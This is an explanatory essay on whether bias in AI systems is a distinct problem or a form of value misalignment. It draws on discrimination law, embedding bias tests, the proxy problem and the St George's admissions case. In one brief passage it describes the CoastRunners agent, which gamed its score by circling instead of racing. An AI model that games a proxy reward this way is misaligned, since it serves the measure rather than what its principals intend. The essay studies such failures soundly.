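# Is Bias in AI a Special Problem or One Case of the Value-Alignment Problem?

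## What "bias", "alignment" and "special" mean in this dispute

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI), in the everyday sense, means that an AI system treats some social groups worse than others. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces public awareness of it to investigations in the 2010s. Journalists reported in 2016 that software widely used across the United States to predict reoffending was biased against racial minorities, and researchers found in 2018 that the accuracy of commercial face-recognition products varied with gender and skin tone. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have since argued about whether bias is a problem of its own or one case of the value-alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems act according to the intentions or values of the people they should serve. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a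 good deal of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### How a model learns from data

Most of the systems in question use machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a decision from past cases instead of engineers writing them out. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) give the example of a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. The university must first define success as something it can measure, such as first-year grades or salary after graduation. Each student's result on that measure is called the label. Staff then gather records of past students, each pairing what the university knew at the start, such as school marks and chosen subjects, with the student's label. A learning algorithm searches these records for a formula that predicts the label well from the information known at the start.

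What counts as good depends on the objective, the quantity that training makes the system minimise or maximise. A common choice is the average error over the $n$ past students:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is what the university knew about student $i$, $y_i$ is the label, $f$ is the formula, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the gap between the guess and the label. The finished formula is the model. Staff apply it to new applicants, whose results nobody knows yet, and act on its predictions. The language models behind chatbots are first trained in much the same way, with the next piece of a text as the label.

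People make choices all along this route that affect who benefits. Suppose that minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. A model that predicts first-year grades will then rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades, and an admissions office that relies on it will reject more of them. Fazelpour and Danks note that the same predictions may work in the minority's favour if the university uses them to decide who gets extra support. The choice to minimise average error also matters. Imagine 1,000 past students, 100 of them from a minority. One formula misjudges 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority, which makes 85 errors. Another misjudges 10% of each group, which makes 100. Training on average error selects the first. Stinson (2022) points out in *Fuck the Algorithm* that developers often treat mean accuracy as the obvious goal, even though it is a choice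 that favours people near the middle of the distribution.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an older, more neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. Fazelpour and Danks add that the deviation must be systematic. Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) builds a general theory on the same idea, meant to cover coins and referees as well as people's beliefs. A referee whose mistakes fall at random on both teams is poor but unbiased. A charge of bias is also incomplete without a specified standard. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. Its model may fit Pittsburgh perfectly and still be biased as a model of driving in the United States.

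The norm may be statistical, such as the accuracy of an estimate or the representativeness of a sample, or moral, such as the fairness of a decision. Something can violate either norm without violating the other. When Danks and London wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures depart from the make-up of the population, but judging whether anyone has been wronged also requires a moral baseline and further facts about how the figures came about. Developers may also introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. For example, a model that allocates health care will help to shape the future population, so they might train it on data that show the distribution they want instead of the present one.

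The opposite case, in which a model is accurate but people disagree about whether it is fair, is harder. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, 2025) gives the example of a bank's model that grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The gap vanishes once one controls for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left the minority worse off on all of these, and its members really are less likely to repay. Some people will call the model unbiased because it predicts correctly, while others will call it biased because it deepens an inequality that injustice produced. The article argues that calling an algorithm biased, in a law or a campaign, amounts to a moral demand, and that one may press such a demand only if nobody could reasonably reject it. It argues that most current definitions fail this test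 because they presuppose egalitarian views of justice. The test is very strict, but a reader who rejects it can still accept that people who use the word "bias" often assume a theory of justice.

Philosophers also disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) describes a woman, Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. The first evaluator has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary unsuitable, for reasons that would not survive questioning. The third is a computer program trained on data about which past students had successful careers. All three get from "woman" to "unsuitable", but in different ways. Johnson concludes that bias is best defined by its function, which is to select one conclusion when the evidence leaves several open. Human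 vision does this by interpreting scenes as if light came from above. A learning program also needs assumptions that go beyond its data, which computer scientists call inductive biases, because without them it could not predict anything about new cases. In this sense every working model is biased, and this is not in itself a flaw.

One objection to Kelly's account is that it counts too many things as bias. His book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a referee who always makes the same wrong call, equally often against both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules, yet we would call him incompetent, not biased. Kelly's defence is that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use, so it may differ from ordinary speech in marginal cases. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), he argues against Johnson that many standard cases of bias do not involve evidence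 that leaves the answer open. This seems right about Mary's first evaluator if her marks are excellent, because he then disregards clear evidence. Berker (2025) goes further in *Comments on Kelly* and objects to positing a separate, non-pejorative sense of "bias" at all.

The dispute about AI does not depend on which account of bias is right. It concerns social bias, which treats people worse or better because of a group they belong to. Johnson uses Mary's three rejections as examples, and grants that Kelly's account can also explain them, as departures from the norms of heeding evidence and respecting people.

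### Where a bias lies and who answers for it

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early and still influential classification of bias. They call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, and they sort cases by source. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the designers, and usually predates the system. Technical bias comes from the limits and workings of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every option or a faulty formalisation of a vague concept. Emergent bias arises once the system is in use, for instance when a system that relies on written instructions is used by people who cannot read.

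Stinson finds the scheme too coarse for present purposes. For example, the smartphone app Street Bump detected jolts during car rides and reported them so that a city could direct road repairs. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. One can call this preexisting bias because the inequality was already there, technical bias because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent bias because the designers had misjudged the users.

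Stinson's central example contains no machine learning at all. In the 2020/2021 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils who were studying online to virtual classes in alphabetical order of surname. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, and the classes at the end of the alphabet went without. Pupils whose names began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons to begin. The first letter of a surname had acted as a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for race. From American census data for 2000 Stinson calculates that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. (Johnson's name for the general difficulty, that harmless-looking features can stand in for group membership, is the proxy problem.)

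Alphabetical order can be harmless elsewhere. Stinson supervised a university exam in a hall that held the last alphabetical section of a large course. All but one of the roughly 80 students with Z surnames were Asian, but their hall had the same desks and lighting as the others, so nobody was disadvantaged. Alphabetical order did harm in Toronto because it was used to distribute something scarce. Better data could not have helped, because the pupils' names were already correct. This counts against a view common among AI researchers, which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, expressed in 2020 as "ML systems are biased when data is biased".

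Stinson uses such cases to distinguish where in a system a bias lies from who, if anyone, is to blame for it. A bias may lie in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model or the way people use it. Responsibility ranges from deliberate discrimination, through recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) and negligence (overlooking a risk one should have seen), to cases where no individual is at fault. In Toronto, for example, the bias lay in the use of an ordering rule to ration teachers, but Stinson considers it a grey area whether the boards were negligent.

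The British school-leaving grades of 2020 show a bias that lay in a model and not in its data. After the pandemic forced officials to cancel final exams, they used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had given. The data included every school's past results, but the model tied pupils' grades so closely to their school's record that pupils could not receive a top grade if their school had never produced one, however good their work. Grades rose on average at fee-paying schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods.

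### Two questions inside value alignment

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does or pursues and what the people it should serve intend or value. A common example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It was trained to maximize its score, as a proxy for racing well, but it collected points by circling endlessly and never finished the race.

Everyone could agree on what the boat should have done. The difficulty was the technical one of building a system that reliably does what it ought to do. There is also a normative question about which values a system should follow and who has the right to choose them. The two questions are partly linked, because a method that works by maximising a quantity suits some moral theories better than others. It is easier to have a system maximise total welfare than to have it respect rights that no gain in welfare may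 override. Birhane complains that alignment research has mostly pursued the technical question and left the normative one alone.

Bias raises both. A model that is meant to predict students' ability but actually predicts how hard their first year was has a fault that the university would want to fix. The bank's model predicts repayment, as the bank intended, so from the bank's side it has no such fault. Whether it is misaligned depends on its principals, meaning those on whose behalf it acts or whose interests it should respect. The model is aligned if the bank is the only principal, but it may not be if the applicants count as well.

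### Three senses of "special"

Someone who calls bias in AI a special problem may mean that it differs from other bias in its origin, its effects, or the remedies it needs. Settling one of these questions does not settle the others.

When a hiring model copies the preferences of past recruiters, its bias has a familiar origin. But if hundreds of firms use the model, they will all reject an applicant it rates low, which no single prejudiced recruiter could bring about. A person can therefore think the bias is special in its effects but not in its origin, and still think that existing discrimination law, properly enforced, is a sufficient remedy.

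K-means is a basic method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the cluster centres to keep the total distance from points to centres small. Stinson reports a demonstration by Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off. When set to find two clusters, the method puts both centres inside the large group. This follows from the objective and the shape of the data, without any prejudice going in. If a health authority sited two clinics this way, the small group would be no worse off than if a planner had forgotten about it, so the effect would be ordinary. The remedy, however, was specific to the method. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective, and each group got a centre.

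Remedies can differ even when the origin and effect are the same. People can argue with Mary's first evaluator about his belief. The program that rejects her has no such belief, so its developers have to change its data, objective or use.

"Special" also needs a comparison. Bias in AI may differ from bias in people and institutions, or from other failures of AI systems, such as the circling boat. Someone who classes it with the boat denies only that it differs from other AI failures.

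There are four views in this dispute. The first is that a biased machine repeats human prejudice it has learned from data. The second is that the machine is like an institution, whose rules and routines can disadvantage a group even if nobody there wishes the group harm. The third is that bias is a form of misalignment, in which a system pursues an objective that falls short of what its principals value. The philosopher Travis LaCroix, for example, defines alignment problems by a structure that biased systems share. The fourth is that machine learning has made bias a new kind of problem, through its scale, its opacity (the difficulty of finding out why a system reached a decision) or the statistical patterns it can exploit. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by using the first to explain where the hiring model's bias came from and the fourth to explain what the model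 then does to applicants.

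## The view that machine bias is human prejudice learned from data

St George's Hospital Medical School in London once screened applicants with a program whose rules were based on a careful study of how its own staff chose. In 1988 an inquiry found that the program unfairly rejected women and people whose names did not sound European. People had written the staff's habits into that program by hand, but a machine-learning system can learn such habits from data. In *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (*Synthese*, 2020), Gabbrielle Johnson uses this and other cases to argue that human and machine biases are alike in where they come from, how they work and how hard they are to remove.

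### A stereotype that appears in no rule

Johnson's model uses k-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest learning methods. The program stores past cases with their labels and gives a new case the most common label among the k stored cases most similar to it. Johnson first has it tell skis from snowboards by length and width. If the five nearest neighbours of an unknown object are four snowboards and one ski, the program labels it a snowboard. She then has the program classify people by age as "good with computers" or "bad with computers".

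Suppose the program has records of eleven people. Those aged 17, 21, 24, 30, 41 and 66 are good with computers, and those aged 35, 62, 70, 73 and 78 are bad. A 69-year-old woman applies. With k set to 5, the program calculates the distance $|69 - a_i|$ to each stored age $a_i$ and keeps the five smallest, which belong to the people aged 70, 66, 73, 62 and 78. Four of them are bad with computers, so the program labels her bad too. It labels a 23-year-old man good, also by four votes to one. If the 66-year-old's record were deleted and she then applied, the program would wrongly label her bad, because her four closest neighbours are all bad with computers.

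The program subtracts, ranks and takes a vote, and it would process data about skis in the same way. It behaves as if it had a rule that the elderly are bad with computers, but its code contains no rule about old people. The stereotype lies only in how the stored cases are distributed by age. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

The records could have become skewed in several ways. The programmer might have collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home to use social media. Or the person who labelled the cases might have been prejudiced and marked older people as bad with computers when they were not. Better data collection would fix both problems. But even a careful random sample could be skewed if older people in that society really do have more trouble with computers, perhaps because of how society has treated them. Johnson thinks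 this is arguably the source of many real cases, and she doubts whether unproblematic training data exist at all for some social questions. The phrase "human prejudice" also fits such data poorly, since they may record only the effects of earlier prejudice on people's lives and not anyone's attitude.

### The same pattern in a person's head

Johnson then imagines several people who help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. One says openly that Jan is old and that old people are bad with computers. This bias is explicit, and a belief links the premise to the conclusion. Another helps Jan just as readily but cannot say why, and sincerely says that old people are as good with computers as anyone.

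If someone assumes that Jan needs help because Jan is elderly, yet doesn't consciously believe that elderly people need help, the usual explanation is that she believes it unconsciously. Johnson points out that this person may not believe it at all. Her mind might instead compare Jan with people she has met before, much as a program can compare a new case with its training examples. She would then conclude that Jan needs help without any stored belief about the elderly, conscious or not. Most theories distinguish implicit from explicit bias by whether the person is aware of it, but Johnson distinguishes them by whether the mind represents the stereotype anywhere. If Johnson is right, an attempt to find and correct a hidden belief could fail because there is no such belief.

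Johnson argues only that the colleague's bias might work in this way, and she offers no experiments to show that it does. She also allows that the comparison could fail, for instance if psychologists discovered that human bias essentially involves feeling, which a machine may be unable to have. But her argument does defeat one quick reason for treating human and machine bias as different, that people hold stereotypes while programs only process numbers.

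### Measuring the human side

The standard way to measure human bias in hiring is a résumé audit, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took distinctively white and Black first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, checked with people in public places in Chicago that the names suggested the intended race, and assigned the names to résumés at random. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a Black-sounding name on one of each pair.

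Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Employers who described themselves as equal-opportunity employers treated résumés with Black-sounding names no better than other employers did.

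Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the page can explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan list several limits of the design. They counted callbacks, not jobs or wages. Names were their only signal of race, and some employers may have missed it. They covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, though many people find work through acquaintances. The audit also cannot show what employers were thinking, and Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that existing economic models of discrimination explain their full results poorly.

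Psychologists have tried to detect prejudice in people's thinking with the Implicit Association Test. People sort words as fast as they can by pressing keys, and the instructions change which categories share a key. If they are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped, the testers infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. The same method can compare people's associations with Black and white names.

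Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this test for word embeddings, an older language technology than today's chatbots. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. The paper tested a set called GloVe, which was built from 840 billion words of web text and gave 300 numbers to each of 2.2 million words. Words used in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. In place of reaction time, the test uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which measures how similar they are.

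Take the flowers and insects. Let $X$ be 25 flower names, $Y$ 25 insect names, $A$ 25 pleasant words such as "caress" and "sunrise", and $B$ 25 unpleasant ones such as "filth" and "murder". The score of a single word $w$ is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

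So "tulip" gets a score, "maggot" gets a score, and so on through both lists. The effect size is the gap between the average flower and the average insect, divided by the standard deviation of all 50 scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

This measure cannot exceed 2, and would reach 2 only if all the flowers had one score and all the insects had another, lower one. The result was 1.50. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers compared it with the gaps from dividing the same 50 words into two equal lists in other ways. Fewer than one division in ten million gave a larger gap.

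They found the expected association in every test they tried, including these:

| Comparison | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| White or Black names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names with career (against family) | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics or arts with male terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
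| Science or arts with male terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young or old people's names with pleasant words | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns of the table show associations in the same direction. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the human figures describe how people differ in their reaction times and the software figures describe how words differ in their positions. The table therefore does not show that the software is more sexist than people about careers.

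The embedding also contained plain facts. Across 50 occupations, the association of a job's name with female words closely followed the percentage of American workers in that job who were women, with a correlation of 0.90. The same counting of neighbouring words had produced the stereotypes and the employment statistics, and nothing in the vectors marks which is which. In the 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, drew the conclusion that one can tell prejudice from other regularities only by its harmful consequences. Removing it therefore takes knowledge of a society, and an algorithm alone cannot do it. (The published title dropped "necessarily" and changed "human" to "human-like".)

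Caliskan and colleagues propose that people may absorb these associations just by learning to speak, much as a program absorbs them by processing text. They treat this as the default hypothesis, which researchers should rule out before they explain prejudiced decisions by open hostility or by institutions. They ran the names from the 2004 audit through their test and found the white names closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 depending on the word list. This result is consistent with employers acting on associations they had picked up unawares, but it is equally consistent with some of them knowingly disliking Black applicants, since people with conscious prejudices also write text.

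*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) similarly criticizes the embedding test for measuring a mixture of explicit and implicit bias. The summary in *Science*, which published Caliskan and colleagues' paper, based the importance of their results on the predictive value of the Implicit Association Test, but psychologists dispute how well a person's score predicts what that person will do. They also disagree, as Johnson notes, about whether the biases the test detects are really unconscious and about what "implicit" means. The embedding results are therefore good evidence that text contains human associations, but weaker evidence about why people discriminate. The audit is better evidence about discrimination because it recorded what employers did.

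### The Proxy Problem

Johnson argues that withholding sensitive information from a model often changes little, because of the proxy problem. A bank that may not use race in its lending can delete race from the records before training, but if race correlates with repayment in those records and postcode correlates with race, the model will rely on postcode as the next best predictor. In the toy program, one could replace each person's age with their trust in Fox News, whose viewers had a median age of 65. The points would fall along the line in much the same order, and the program would again classify older people as bad with computers.

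People do this too. Johnson also describes a colleague who never thinks about Jan's age but concludes that she will need help solely because she trusts Fox News. He would deny being biased against old people, and he might never notice that he was. Employers in the 2004 audit responded to addresses as well as names. Bertrand and Mullainathan had assigned the addresses at random, and applicants from wealthier, better educated or whiter neighbourhoods received more callbacks.

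Machine bias still differs from human bias in degree. A common remedy for human bias is to withhold information, as orchestras have done by having musicians audition behind a screen. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022), which examines American employment law, warns that this remedy may not work for machine learning systems, because they are good at finding proxies for race when the data contain any. A recruiter reading a résumé without a name can guess at race from an address or a club, but a model with thousands of résumés and hundreds of features can combine many clues that are each too weak for a person to notice.

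Another remedy is to break the pattern in the data. Johnson imagines a program that classifies people as presidential or unpresidential by skin tone and how femininely they dress, trained on everyone who has run for president of the United States. The program classifies a woman in a dress as unpresidential because most of the candidates closest to her in the data lost. If the training data included enough successful candidates who looked like her, dress would no longer help the program predict who is presidential. But more such candidates would have to win first, and they are held back partly by the same bias. Johnson draws the modest lesson that representation matters for human learners as well as for programs.

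Suppressing proxies may also reduce accuracy. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and judges candidates by their publications. By the count she cites, women wrote about 14 to 16% of the papers in philosophy journals, although they made up about a quarter of philosophy faculty. Judging by publications therefore disadvantages women even when the committee doesn't know which candidates are women. The committee could ignore publications, but it would lose a reasonable guide to who will do well by the profession's usual measures. The more proxies a person or program gives up, the less accurate their predictions are likely to become, because past oppression has shaped many of the best available predictors.

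Johnson admits that her argument depends heavily on what "accuracy" means. The standards for a worthwhile candidate developed in a profession that favoured men, and a department with a broader idea of excellence might lose less accuracy than it fears. The dilemma is harder to escape when the outcome is a plain event such as repaying a loan. She mentions, but leaves for later work, the alternative of letting the program use race or sex to offset the effect of the proxies. She concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution, since someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up and for whose sake.

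### What makes one trait a proxy for another

Almost everything about a person correlates a little with race or sex, so a bank that wants to remove every proxy needs to know what counts as one. Johnson calls this "the hard proxy problem" and proposes an answer in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), Hellman tests Johnson's answer and two rival answers on the same cases.

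Hellman takes from Prince and Schwarcz (2020) a statistical account on which a trait is a proxy for race if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with race. The same test applies to other characteristics. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, and its model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with the disease, so it is a proxy for the disease. Now suppose a bank's model refuses loans by postcode and thereby excludes many Black and Latino borrowers. Postcode also tracks wealth, so it would still help to predict repayment among people of the same race. The account therefore implies that postcode is not a proxy for race, which many people will find hard to accept.

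On Johnson's account, a trait is a proxy for a group if it picks out the people it does because of past acts of discrimination against that group. Postcodes qualify because discrimination helped determine where people live. A correlation between the trait and the group is not enough, and Johnson does not require a current one. In the announcement of an earlier talk on the subject in YFile, York University's news site, she also rejects theories that depend on the decision-maker's intentions. The Facebook group is a problem for her account, however, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a perfectly just society.

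American constitutional law takes the intentional view that Johnson rejects. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. It held that the law would count as treating women differently only if the legislature had chosen it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By this standard neither the insurer nor the bank uses a proxy, and machine learning would hardly ever use one.

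Hellman thinks all three accounts describe ways people use the word. For her, the useful question is when we should treat a decision based on the stand-in as if it were based on race or sex itself. Answering it requires a view of what discrimination is and why race and sex deserve protection. She objects that Johnson chooses her cases by whether they feel morally dubious, and so may be answering this moral question while presenting her theory as a description. The objection seems fair, but Johnson's historical test could still be one answer to the moral question.

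### Whether prejudice needs intention

If prejudice means contempt, machines cannot be prejudiced, because a program has no desires and feels no contempt for anyone. The view that machines have learned human prejudice would then be at best a figure of speech.

To discriminate against someone is, roughly, to treat her worse because of some feature she has, where "because" can refer either to the decision-maker's reasons or to whatever causes the decision. Hellman, who takes this distinction from the philosopher Lily Hu, imagines an employer, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a criterion. Without his noticing, a Black applicant's race lowers his opinion of the applicant, and he hires a white applicant instead. Jack and a program that does the same have both discriminated by race if "because" refers to causes, but neither has if it refers to reasons.

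Either way, Jack and the program belong in the same category. Intention distinguishes deliberate discrimination from other discrimination, and much human discrimination may not be deliberate. Many of the employers in the 2004 audit may have been like Jack. Someone who insists that discrimination depends on a person's reasons has to accept that the audit's 50% gap in callbacks may not have been discrimination at all, but some other kind of unfairness.

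Intention matters to blame. One can blame an openly racist employer, and perhaps Jack for not checking himself, but it makes no sense to blame a program, so any blame has to go to the people who built it or chose to use it. Whether intention also changes the wrong done to the applicant depends on what makes discrimination wrong. If the wrong is that Jamal loses a job because of his race, it is the same whoever or whatever rejects him. If the wrong is that he is held in contempt, neither the program nor Jack commits it.

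Hellman's own theory is that discrimination by race or sex is wrong because it expresses that some people count for less, which an action can do without anyone intending it. One of her cases is a hiring system that marked down graduates of two women's colleges, including Wellesley, though nobody had programmed it to avoid women. Because people know Wellesley as a women's college, rejecting its graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so she would treat it as sex discrimination. She finds the postcode case less clear-cut, but thinks the public memory of racial exclusion by neighbourhood gives it a similar meaning.

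This theory seems to give less protection when a model builds its proxy for race from hundreds of details that mean nothing to anyone. *Learning to Discriminate* discusses a criminal sentencing tool that never receives race but learns a perfect proxy for it. It argues that, on some accounts of why discrimination is wrong, using this tool would probably be worse than using an older one whose proxies match race only roughly. A defendant whom the tool rates as dangerous would have reason to agree, even if the features it used meant nothing to the public.

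### Biases that the data did not supply

Johnson's account explains how an unbiased method can turn skewed records into biased decisions. It explains less about methods that add bias, such as those in Stinson's cases, where accurate records still led to unfair results.

Her own toy program can do this. With k set to 11, all eleven people in the made-up records would vote on every new case. Since six are good with computers and five are bad, the program would call everyone good, including the woman of 69. The same records would no longer produce a bias against the old, but the program would also be unable to tell people apart. A developer's choice of a large k can also hurt a small group, without prejudice on anyone's part. If the records contain ten members of a minority and k is 21 or more, people from outside the minority will always cast most of the votes on its members, however accurate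 the records are.

Models can also end up more biased than their data. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites work by Zhao and colleagues (2017) on systems that label the contents of images. The training data contained gender bias, and the trained models showed more of it. Even if human prejudice explains the bias in the data, something in the training must have increased it.

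## The view that machine bias is institutional bias

An organisation can disadvantage a group through its ordinary rules even if nobody who applies them wishes the group harm. The Toronto school boards did this when they filled virtual classes in alphabetical order. On the institutional view, a biased AI system resembles such a rule. Its effects depend on the organisation that uses it and the society around it, so a prejudiced person somewhere in the history of the data would explain only part of them.

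### Institutional racism and redlining

The term "institutional racism" comes from *Black Power* (1967), by the civil rights organiser Kwame Ture, then known as Stokely Carmichael, and the political scientist Charles Hamilton. They compare two causes of death among Black children in Birmingham, Alabama. When white terrorists killed children by bombing a Black church, most of the country deplored it. By their count, 500 Black babies also died in the city each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical care. Those deaths had no identifiable culprit and drew far less condemnation.

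Ture and Hamilton wrote that institutional racism relies on anti-Black attitudes throughout society, and that people who would never bomb a church still support officials who keep Black families in slums. Later theorists dropped attitudes from the definition. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, follow the philosopher Charles Mills, who locates racism in unequal structures of power. On this account, an institution can be racist even if nobody in it has racist beliefs or intentions.

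Redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to people in certain neighbourhoods, shows how prejudice can start a pattern that later continues without it. The name comes from 1930s maps on which the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an American federal agency, marked in red the areas it considered riskiest for lenders. Kassam and Marino classify redlining as intentional discrimination, with neighbourhood as a neutral-looking proxy for race. But families who could not get a mortgage had no house to pass on. Decades later, a loan officer who applies the same criteria to everyone and has never heard of the maps may turn down their grandchildren because they have few savings and no property to offer as security.

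### Griggs and disparate impact

The US Supreme Court addressed rules of this kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it openly confined Black workers to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. It then dropped this policy but required a high-school diploma from workers who wanted to leave the labour department. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, the company also began to require new employees in the better-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests.

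The same requirements applied to everyone, but Black people were less likely to meet them. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two. The Court linked the gap to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools.

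The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish school. The Supreme Court still ruled against it. Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives for them, so good intentions did not excuse requirements that acted as "built-in headwinds" against a minority. An employer could keep such a requirement only by showing business necessity, which meant showing that it related to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements did, and white workers who had joined before the diploma rule were doing well without diplomas.

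Lawyers call this disparate impact: a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. As Kassam and Marino describe American practice, it counts against an employer if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. A diploma requirement that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men could meet falls well short, since 12 is only about 35% of 34. The Supreme Court weakened the Griggs rule in 1989 by moving the burden of proof to employees, and EBSCO's reference article on the case recounts that Congress restored it in 1991. (The 1979 decision on preference for veterans, which turned on intention, concerned the Constitution and not this statute.)

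The Court added that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people because of their origins. An employer may therefore keep a test that predicts job performance, even if it excludes many more Black applicants than white ones. This matters for machine learning because developers train models to predict. Jason Bent, whose work Kassam and Marino cite, points out that a model's predictive success may itself establish business necessity, which would leave only the question of whether what it predicts is relevant to the job.

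### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote a program by hand to copy how the school's selectors judged applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and to make decisions more consistent by giving every applicant the same evaluation. In 1979 the program and the selectors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

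*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that the school had about 2,000 applicants a year (IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500). The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed, so most rejections happened at the screening stage. The application form did not ask about race, and the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An inquiry by the Commission for Racial Equality found that applicants with non-European names were at a 15-point disadvantage and that women were at a three-point disadvantage on average. As many as 60 people a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

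Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes how he came across the program in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked the administrator using it, William Evans, to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and a high score meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties in the Commission's findings, which supports Collier's recollection, published 34 years later. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission. According to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its procedures.

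Collier says that many of the institution's staff were racist and sexist, and the *Blot on the Profession* editorial stresses that the program added no new bias. But once the rules were in the program, the bias could continue without prejudiced people. If every prejudiced selector had retired in 1982, applicants with non-European names would still have lost 15 points. A senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong, and many of the staff who took part in selection did not know what it contained. The Commission therefore aimed its recommendations at the organisation. It wanted everyone involved in selection to find out what such a program does, and no one to have sole charge of any stage.

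St George's nevertheless had a larger share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools, 12% compared with 5% at Westminster. These figures can't show that Westminster's selectors were more biased, because nobody had recorded how many minority applicants each school had. But they do give a reason to doubt that having people do the selecting made the other schools fairer.

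### Accurate predictions in an unjust society

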